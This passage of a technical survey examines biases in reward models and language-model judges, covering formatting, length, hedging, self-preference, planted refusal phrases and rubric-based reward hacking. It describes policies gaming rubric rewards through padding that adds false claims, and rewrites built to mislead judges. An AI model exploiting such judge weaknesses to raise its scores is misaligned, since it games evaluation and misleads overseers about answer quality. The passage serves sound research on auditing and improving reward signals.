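| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

The safety figures support the suspicion about apologies. The right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and refusals usually contain an apology, so a reward model that only detects apologies would score well on safety. Some of the gain from reversing the Arena votes could have come from detecting apologies. The phrase in the mathematics section looks like one model's verbal habit, and if it is, it identifies which model wrote the response.

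The same clue can favour a response in one dataset and count against it in another. Long responses are usually chosen in the delta-learning pairs from Qwen3, but the benchmark's Focus section penalises them. A reward model that learned from such pairs to score long responses higher would lose points there, so such a benchmark can penalise some shortcuts while rewarding others. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns predicted the label.

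Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so their results show which shortcuts are available but not which ones a reward model uses. Their experiments with older text classifiers show that a model may not use every available shortcut. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that predicted the labels in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither classifier.

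### Planting a refusal phrase

A more direct way to find out whether a reward model uses a clue is to plant one. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in an early experiment in *InfAlign*. They added "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of every preferred response in the harmlessness data, and "Sure" in the helpfulness data. For the test, they put the phrases on the responses that people had not preferred. A reward model that had learned the phrase instead of the content would choose wrongly.

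The experiment tested calibration, which replaces a response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones when the phrases were swapped between the preferred and rejected responses, and the researchers concluded that calibration reduces reliance on planted clues.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Balashankar and colleagues prove that exact calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If the phrase makes a reward model prefer the worse response, calibrating its scores should not change that preference. The gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps the approximation they used in practice or the way the test counted ties.

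## Which surface features do language-model judges reward?

Instead of collecting preference data, a developer can ask an existing language model to judge the responses. The judge can check a response for accuracy and give reasons for its verdict, which a log-ratio cannot do. But most judges are tuned models with biases from their own training, and the developer's prompt and scoring rules can add more.

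### How a verdict becomes a reward

In pairwise judging, the judge reads two responses and names the better one. The developer can use that choice directly as the label of a preference pair. The probabilities that the judge gives to the two possible verdicts provide a finer score. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculated it as

score(A) = p("A") / (p("A") + p("B"))

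Judges often favour the response in a particular position, so the researchers swapped the two responses, asked again and averaged the scores. A response that scores 0.75 when shown first and 0.55 when shown second gets 0.65.

In direct scoring, the judge gives a single response a number, which can be used directly as the reward. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) notes that context easily influences such scores when the judge has no reference answer, and that comparing two responses reduces the problem. But pairwise comparison can magnify a small bias. If two responses are equally good and the judge slightly prefers bold type, the bold one may win every time, and the label doesn't record how narrow the win was.

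A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the answers. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, criteria with positive weights name things a response should do, and criteria with negative weights name faults:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

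The result lies between 0 and 1. Formatting can raise the reward directly if it is one of the criteria, or indirectly if it leads the judge to score the other criteria more leniently.

Developers can also try to stop a judge from rewarding surface features through its prompt. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge not to reward length, headings, confident wording or polish by themselves, and not to penalise a short response that fully meets a criterion. Developers have to know which features to list, and these vary between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias towards longer responses in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork.

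### Length, formatting and confident tone

JudgeBiasBench tests how easily irrelevant features change a judge's verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built it from pairs of responses that people had already compared. For features of style, a language model removed the feature from the better response in a pair and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. For example, a wrong answer about which of two decimals is larger might gain the word "Undoubtedly".

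A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where its choice still matched the human preference. This filter helps exclude pairs in which rewriting made the worse response the better one. It also removes pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged because of the new style, so the test may understate how often strong judges make mistakes.

The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The last column below shows the average across all twelve types of bias in the benchmark, which also include flattery, citations, the order of the responses and mentions of gender or race.

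| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

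Auto-J and Prometheus, two models trained specifically to judge, are among the most easily misled. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such training may encourage reliance on superficial patterns. But these models are also small and older, so the training may not be the only reason. The benchmark tests explicit reward models on nine of the twelve types, and their overall rates ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%.

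Some of the changed verdicts reflect instability rather than bias. Across all twelve tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 changes from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, which is below chance.

The result for confident tone is also open to interpretation, because the rewriting makes the better response sound less sure. When hedges carry real information about accuracy, a judge has some reason to score a hedged claim lower. In these pairs, though, judges that had reached the right verdict before the rewriting reached the wrong one after it, so at least some of them gave tone more weight than content.

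### Searching for unknown biases

A fixed list of twelve can miss whatever its designers didn't think of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search, using a large "teacher" model to look for weaknesses in a smaller judge:

1. Start with seven known biases. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each pair so that it appeals to one of them.
2. The judge compares the responses and explains its choices. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
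3. The teacher reads these explanations, names possible new biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher applies each new bias to the worse responses in a second dataset, JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.
5. The process repeats, up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. On average, the biases raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points. The increase was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had made the fewest mistakes there before the rewriting.

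Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family had fewer detectable biases: 48 for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 27 for 7 billion and 19 for 14 billion. These counts are probably too high, because any rise in the error rate, however small, was enough to confirm a bias. The smallest model was wrong 48.6% of the time before any rewriting, which is close to guessing, so random variation alone could have confirmed some of its 48 biases.

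The researchers also used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. Four of the five strong models they tried on it did no better than guessing. The test shows that deliberate rewriting can mislead strong judges, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary responses mislead them. Reinforcement learning of a policy is closer to deliberate rewriting, since training favours whatever raises the judge's score.

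### Why rubrics favour longer answers

Rubrics seem to protect against judges' preference for longer answers, because each criterion covers something specific. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) partly supports this. Among answers to the same question, all six judges tended to score longer ones higher (median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74). But one group of writers wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two groups' average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). The judges appeared to reward the number of criteria an answer covered, which tends to rise with length, rather than length itself.

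A rubric that mostly lists things to include can still push a policy towards longer answers by rewarding coverage. In 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that items checking whether a response contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items checking for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but there are far too many ways to be wrong or irrelevant to list them all.

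The instructions for writing rubrics can create the imbalance. Those in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) allow weights of up to 5 for desirable items but only −1 or −2 for pitfalls. Many of the pitfalls also begin with "Does not mention", so a response has to mention more to avoid the penalty.

Suppose a rubric has five desirable items, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and one factual error to avoid, with a weight of −2. A short answer meets the first three items and avoids the error. A padded answer meets all five but makes the error.

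| Weight of the error | Short, correct answer | Padded answer with the error |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14/17 = 0.82 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| −3 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| −4 | 16/19 = 0.84 | 15/19 = 0.79 |

With the original weight, the padded answer wins even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly. The two answers tie when the penalty for the error is 3, which is exactly what the padding gains from the last two items. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same principle by having a judge raise the weight of each item about something to avoid, so that the penalty for violating it is at least as large as what an answer could gain by satisfying more of the other items. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instead changes the rubric's wording. It instructs the rubric writer to ask, for example, whether each part advances the task, rather than merely list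 whether an answer mentions A or B.

Judges can also credit a response for points it only appears to cover. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all marked it as unmet. In about a third of these cases, the criterion required several things and the response included only some of them. In another fifth, the response addressed the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

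The problem remained when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions with a reliable judge. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

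Mahmoud and colleagues describe their explanation as correlational. Answers became longer and contained more false claims as training went on, and longer answers satisfied more of the rubric items that check for content. They didn't rebalance the rubric and retrain, which would test the explanation directly.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that favours the style it writes in will also reward that style in other models. Wataoka and colleagues tested for this self-preference using votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured how often a judge agreed with voters who preferred its response, then subtracted how often it agreed with voters who preferred the other model's, so a score of 0 means no bias. GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its response (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.4%), giving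 a score of 0.52. Three of the eight judges had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own responses.

In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began with an incidental disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 Turbo simply gave a list. When the two models acted as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human voter in preferring the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own response.

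#### A preference for probable text

Nobody had told the judges which responses were theirs. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text they find probable, and that their own text is usually the most probable. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A response has a perplexity of 2 if the judge gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

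For six open models, the researchers sorted pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses and calculated how often the model, acting as judge, and human voters chose the first. Five of the six models clearly favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four of those five did so more strongly than the voters. Among pairs with similar differences in perplexity, four of the six models chose their own responses about as often as they chose other models' responses. For those four, a response's perplexity seemed to matter more than whether the model had written it. The researchers could not include GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because its probabilities were unavailable.

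A judge of this kind would reward any habit that its training had made probable, such as an opening phrase or a bulleted layout. Its reward would resemble the tuned model's log-probability in a log-ratio, but without the reference model's log-probability subtracted, so it would also reward habits that were already common before tuning.

Later results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as both writers and judges. They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the response had failed it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

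A program supplied the correct verdicts for two of the benchmarks. IFEval checks whether a response follows simple instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench checks whether code passes tests. For HealthBench, a majority vote of five judges was the reference.

| Responses compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter by perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
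| Judge identified its own response | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Judge did not identify it | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortest quarter of own responses | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of own responses | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

Familiarity alone doesn't explain self-preference on code, because the preference persisted among the responses to which judges assigned the highest probability. It was much stronger when the judge could identify the response as its own. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make a response both easier to recognise and more likely to be preferred.

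Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics or direct scores. But even with rubrics, GPT-5 inflated its own HealthBench score by about 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it scored other models.

#### The quality objection

A good model's answers may win because they are better. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human votes or program-checked answers partly addresses this objection, but a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, though both kinds of mistake were rare because 97% of its verdicts were correct. When Pombal and colleagues kept only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio fell to 5.5, still well above 1.

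The judge may also repeat its own error. If a model misunderstands a problem when writing an answer, it may misunderstand it in the same way when marking one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for difficult questions:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
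3. Replace its answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the probability was 62.0%, which was 19.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after subtracting the probability of picking other models' wrong answers. The rest probably reflects uncertainty about hard questions.

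This control covers less than a developer choosing a reward would need to know. If a judge favors numbered steps and both wrong answers use them, the subtraction removes that preference because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, but the preference would still affect a reward.

Other designs compare judges with one another. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) subtracts the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it from the average rank it gets from outside judges. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality cancels out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three unrelated judges to measure quality, and finds that both response style and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference.

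*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average across ten judges after controlling for quality and for how strictly each judge scored. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own work and for others', but nearly every other judge also rated its work among the best. Labels saying who wrote a text did change its scores, and familiarity can't explain this because the text itself was identical.

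#### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges were also biased towards student models trained on data written by a language model related to the judge. The related model could be the judge itself, its ancestor or descendant, or another model in the same family. The researchers found this bias harder to detect than previously known ones.

Style passed from one model to another could produce this effect. Sun and colleagues found that student models pick up recognisable habits from the models they learn from. Those habits may be familiar to a judge from the writer's family. In Olmo 3's training, Qwen3 32B was both writer and judge, the closest of the three relationships.

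Pombal and colleagues found that judges also prefer models from their own family, so leaving out a judge's own responses doesn't make it neutral. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and the judges made some of the same mistakes.

### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

Many judges write an explanation before giving a verdict. Researchers call them generative reward models when they serve as a reward. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked in *R-Align* whether the explanations supported the verdicts. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason.

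The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to write or compile a reference explanation for each pair in three preference tests, and then to check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. They define spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose explanations failed this check.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
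| GPT-5 chat | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

These differences do not show up in ordinary accuracy. Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, scored within 0.6 points of each other on all three tests. When the researchers used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy, the reward rose both times, but the policy's general performance improved under Qwen3 14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. Because this comparison had only two judges, something other than their explanations could account for the difference.

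A mismatch does not always mean that a surface feature decided the verdict. The judge may give a different but valid reason, or its written explanation may not describe what produced the choice. Gemini 3 Pro supplied both the references and the checks, so the rates also depend on what that model treats as important.

Training on correct verdicts alone can make the explanations worse. Qwen3 14B's rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9% after such training. The R-Align method gives a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the explanation pass, and 0 otherwise. This lowered the rate to 29.2%, and accuracy was slightly higher than with verdict-only training (76.3% against 75.5%).

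#### Training a judge to ignore immaterial differences

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge separate surface features from substance before it decides. The judge lists the differences between two responses and labels each as material or immaterial. Differences in accuracy, reasoning or compliance with the request are material, while length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric, applies it to both responses and chooses a winner.

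A judge could still decide first and write a rubric to justify its choice. To discourage this, the researchers gave the teacher model only the prompt and the list of differences, not the full responses, when it wrote rubrics for the training examples. They discarded examples that led to the wrong verdict or contained quotations that didn't appear in the responses.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for finding the same differences and criteria as a verified reference list. With K items on the list, the reward is

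reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / K)

Only the first K claims count, and each can match only one reference item. Suppose the reference list has four items and the judge makes six claims. If the first four include one full match and one half match, a correct verdict scores 1.5/4 = 0.375. The last two claims add nothing, so the judge cannot improve its score by listing every difference it can find.

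The version built on Qwen3 8B scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style can mislead a reward model, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. It scored 73.1% on the chat section, where the next best model in the comparison scored 69.8%. But on the easier chat questions of the original RewardBench, it scored 89.4%, while one ordinary explicit reward model scored 99.2%. There is also no label between the two for formatting that is partly decorative and partly useful.

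## What have audits of reward models found?

An explicit reward model returns only a number, whereas a judge can also explain its verdict, though the explanation is sometimes wrong. To find out what the score depends on, researchers have to edit the responses and see how it changes, or look for properties of the text that correlate with it.

### How audits work

Some audits use paired rewrites, in which the reward model scores a response with and without one feature. One measure of the feature's effect is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. A feature with no effect has a win rate of 50%. Another measure is the average difference in reward. The two measures can give different impressions, because a feature that adds 0.01 to every response's reward has a win rate of 100% but may hardly affect training.

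A program can delete bold markers without changing anything else, but adding jargon takes a language model, which may also lengthen the text or tidy its grammar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having the model add the jargon in one rewrite and remove it in a second, then comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites contain the model's unintended changes, so these mostly cancel, but a change that the model makes only when adding jargon, or only when removing it, remains. Paired rewrites also test only the features that somebody has thought of.

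In an automated search, a language model proposes features, which are then tested with paired rewrites. *BiasScope* uses this method to find weaknesses in judges. The search tends to miss features that are absent from the responses the language model reads. It also needs a standard for deciding which preferences are undesirable. If that standard is another language model's verdict, the search will overlook any bias that this model shares with the one being audited.

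One way to audit a reward model is to calculate how probable existing responses are under a particular language model and check whether the more probable ones receive higher rewards. This can detect a preference for a whole writing style, because the auditor does not have to name or isolate a feature. But it cannot establish the cause of the correlation, since responses typical of a good model may receive higher rewards simply because they are better.

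### Formatting

In early work on formatting, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) collected chat responses that contained a given feature and made a second version of each without it, giving 200 pairs per feature. The table shows the win rate of the version with the feature, counting ties as half a win.

| Reward signal | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
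|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX (explicit) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM (explicit) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias (explicit) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr (implicit) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a win rate about 7 points either way. The judge favoured every feature. Bold type was the only one that the explicit reward models all favoured too, and they mostly penalised exclamation marks and emojis. Training on FsfairX would therefore reward a policy for using bold type and penalise it for using emojis.

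Zephyr's reward is a log-ratio between a chat model and the model it started from, and it penalised bold type. Zhang and colleagues note that the chosen and rejected responses in Zephyr's preference data differed less in format than those in other datasets.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases. Formatting bias was not one of them, and the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% with FsfairX to 84.0% with OffsetBias.

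Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They deleted every pair containing the feature from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which only the chosen response had it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the win rate rose from 57.5% to 88.0% for bold type and from 51.0% to 77.5% for lists.

An audit's findings also depend on its prompts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B. The model favoured only bold type on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists when the prompts asked for how-to guides. An audit that averaged over all prompts would have missed this preference for lists. Part of the preference may be sound, since numbered steps make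 a guide easier to follow.

### Style against correctness

A preference for bold type does the most harm when it outweighs a mistake. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, designed a test for this. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, both right and wrong, so a reward model could seldom succeed by recognising the writer. Each response exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

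- Easy: the right response is the longer or more heavily formatted one.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong response is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

A reward model that ignored style would score about equally on easy, normal and hard comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and even a leading one, Skywork-Reward, was right on only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a more recent reward model from Gemma 2 9B that was right on 87.6% of easy comparisons, 70.6% of normal ones and 42.4% of hard ones.

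In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition received a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the false statement raised its reward to 4.66.

These differences are small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 0.18 means a 54% chance of winning, but an accuracy score counts it the same as an advantage of 5. The hard comparisons in open conversation also mix differences in style with differences in coverage. The short responses there average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350, so a long response with one planted error may still contain many true statements that the short one lacks. This objection is weaker for mathematics and code, where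 the wrong response gives a wrong final answer or fails its tests.

### Length

Developers have responded to such results by selecting their training data more carefully. The makers of the Skywork-V2 reward models chose 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the resulting models resist length and formatting biases better than earlier models on RM-Bench.

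Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined three of these Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built from DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they generated a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. They recorded how often each reward model scored each correct version above the wrong solution. A reward model with no length bias should do so equally often for both versions.

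The last two columns of the table show how reward correlates with length in ordinary responses, from −1 (longer always scores lower) to 1 (longer always scores higher). The first of these pools the responses to all prompts in RewardBench 2. The second takes the correlation among 64 responses to each prompt and averages it over prompts.

| Reward model | Correct, concise | Correct, padded | Correlation, all prompts pooled | Correlation, same prompt |
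|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer answers. It does not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths are similar, but it scores the correct solution higher once padding makes it longer. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points on the padded version, so they penalise verbosity strongly enough to score a wrong answer above a right one. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection by developers who tried to remove the older bias. Few readers would prefer a wrong solution to a padded correct one, even if they might like the correct one better without the padding.

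The pooled correlations between length and reward are positive for every model, but they do not necessarily contradict this, because pooling mixes different prompts. If some prompts attract long answers that score highly and others attract short answers that score poorly, reward will rise with length even if length has no effect on the score. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem and is closer to what happens in training. Within prompts, the correlations are small, and three of the four newer models still slightly favour longer responses. The penalty for verbosity is therefore well supported for padded mathematics solutions, but it does not extend to all long answers.

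### How far reward models depart from people

If people like bulleted lists, a reward model that favours them may be doing its job. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgments on the same rewritten pairs. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each, three people compared the two versions of 100 responses, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures:

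- Skew: how often the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher.
- Miscalibration: how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

Audits need to compare both overall skew and agreement on individual pairs. If people and a reward model each favour the more agreeable response half the time, their skews match, but they could still disagree on every pair.

The four reward models were all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset. They favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked structure, so miscalibration (how often the models disagreed with the human majority) was only about 13% for that feature. It was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% over all five features. Some of this disagreement reflects noise in the human judgments, since even a perfect reward model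 would often differ from the majority of three people who were nearly indifferent.

Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and 0.36 with the reward model's preference. The training data may partly explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward model seems to have amplified a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference.

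Some of these features are more incidental than others. Jargon can replace plain words without changing a claim, but vagueness removes information. In one of the researchers' examples, a response explains that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat. The vague version says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". A reward model that scores the vague version higher is wrong about content as well as style.

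### Hedging

Fein and colleagues tested hedges by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They set out how an unbiased reward model should rank four responses:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because it warns the reader. On four sets of questions, the reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when it was hedged and the wrong answer was direct. The last two columns of the table show how often a hedged wrong answer scored higher than the same answer unhedged, which should usually happen under the proposed ranking.

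| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged wrong answer wins, school mathematics | Hedged wrong answer wins, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 62.6% |

#### When a lower score for a hedge is correct

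A reward model scores answers without certainty about whether they are right. Suppose the four responses are worth 1, 0.7, −0.3 and −1, in ranked order, and the answer has a probability p of being right. The direct version is then worth 2p − 1 on average and the hedged version p − 0.3, which are equal at p = 0.7. Scoring the hedge lower is correct at p = 0.95, where the direct version is worth 0.90 and the hedged one 0.65, but it is a mistake at p = 0.5, where the direct version is worth 0 and the hedged one 0.20.

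Any four values in strictly this order produce a threshold, though its location depends on the values. A test for bias should therefore check whether the penalty for hedging shrinks when the answer is doubtful. Fein and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They separated questions on which the reward model ranked the plain correct answer first from those on which it preferred a wrong one, then compared the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer in each group.

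On school mathematics, the Skywork model built from Llama scored the direct version higher 100% of the time in both groups. Its penalty did not vary with its uncertainty, so it looks like a bias against the words themselves. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, the Allen Institute model scored the direct version higher 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% when it had not. This is close to what would be best according to the calculation. But on school mathematics, the same model scored the direct version higher more than 99% of the time in both groups.

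#### Hedged answers and evasive ones

Some cautious responses deserve a low score for another reason. For example, a user might ask whether a potted olive tree will survive the winter outdoors in Edinburgh.

- "Probably, if the pot drains well and you wrap it in hard frost."
- "Plants vary in hardiness, and conditions differ from place to place."

The first response is still a usable answer without the word "probably". The second contains no hedge word and never answers the question, so its content deserves a low score, even if the reward model would also have penalised the word "probably" for the wrong reason.

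The two audits suggest that reward models often get this backwards. Fein and colleagues found a heavy penalty for openly stating doubt, while Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague responses far more than people do. The studies used different reward models, and the vagueness test covered only questions about research on language processing. But a reward model with both tendencies would teach a policy to avoid both saying "I'm not sure" and making specific claims.

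The form of a hedge also affects the reward. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. For RM-Mistral-7B, the explanations included both "assertive decisiveness" and "credibility through quantified uncertainty". To illustrate the second, they added "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", though nothing in the prompt supports that range. A single score for how confident a response sounds would combine these two tendencies, which push in opposite directions.

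Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether that model could answer the question correctly. Among the five models, the correlation was highest for the Skywork model built from Llama, at 0.35, and almost zero for DeBERTa. The Skywork model therefore responds somewhat sensibly to a confidence label, although it penalises a hedged opening almost everywhere.

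#### Answer order and agreement

Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of option order, which doesn't change which answer is correct. When they moved the correct option among positions A to D, every reward model's accuracy changed. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 points, for the Llama-based Skywork model on general knowledge, to 27.7 points, for DeBERTa on school mathematics. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the others tended to favour the first.

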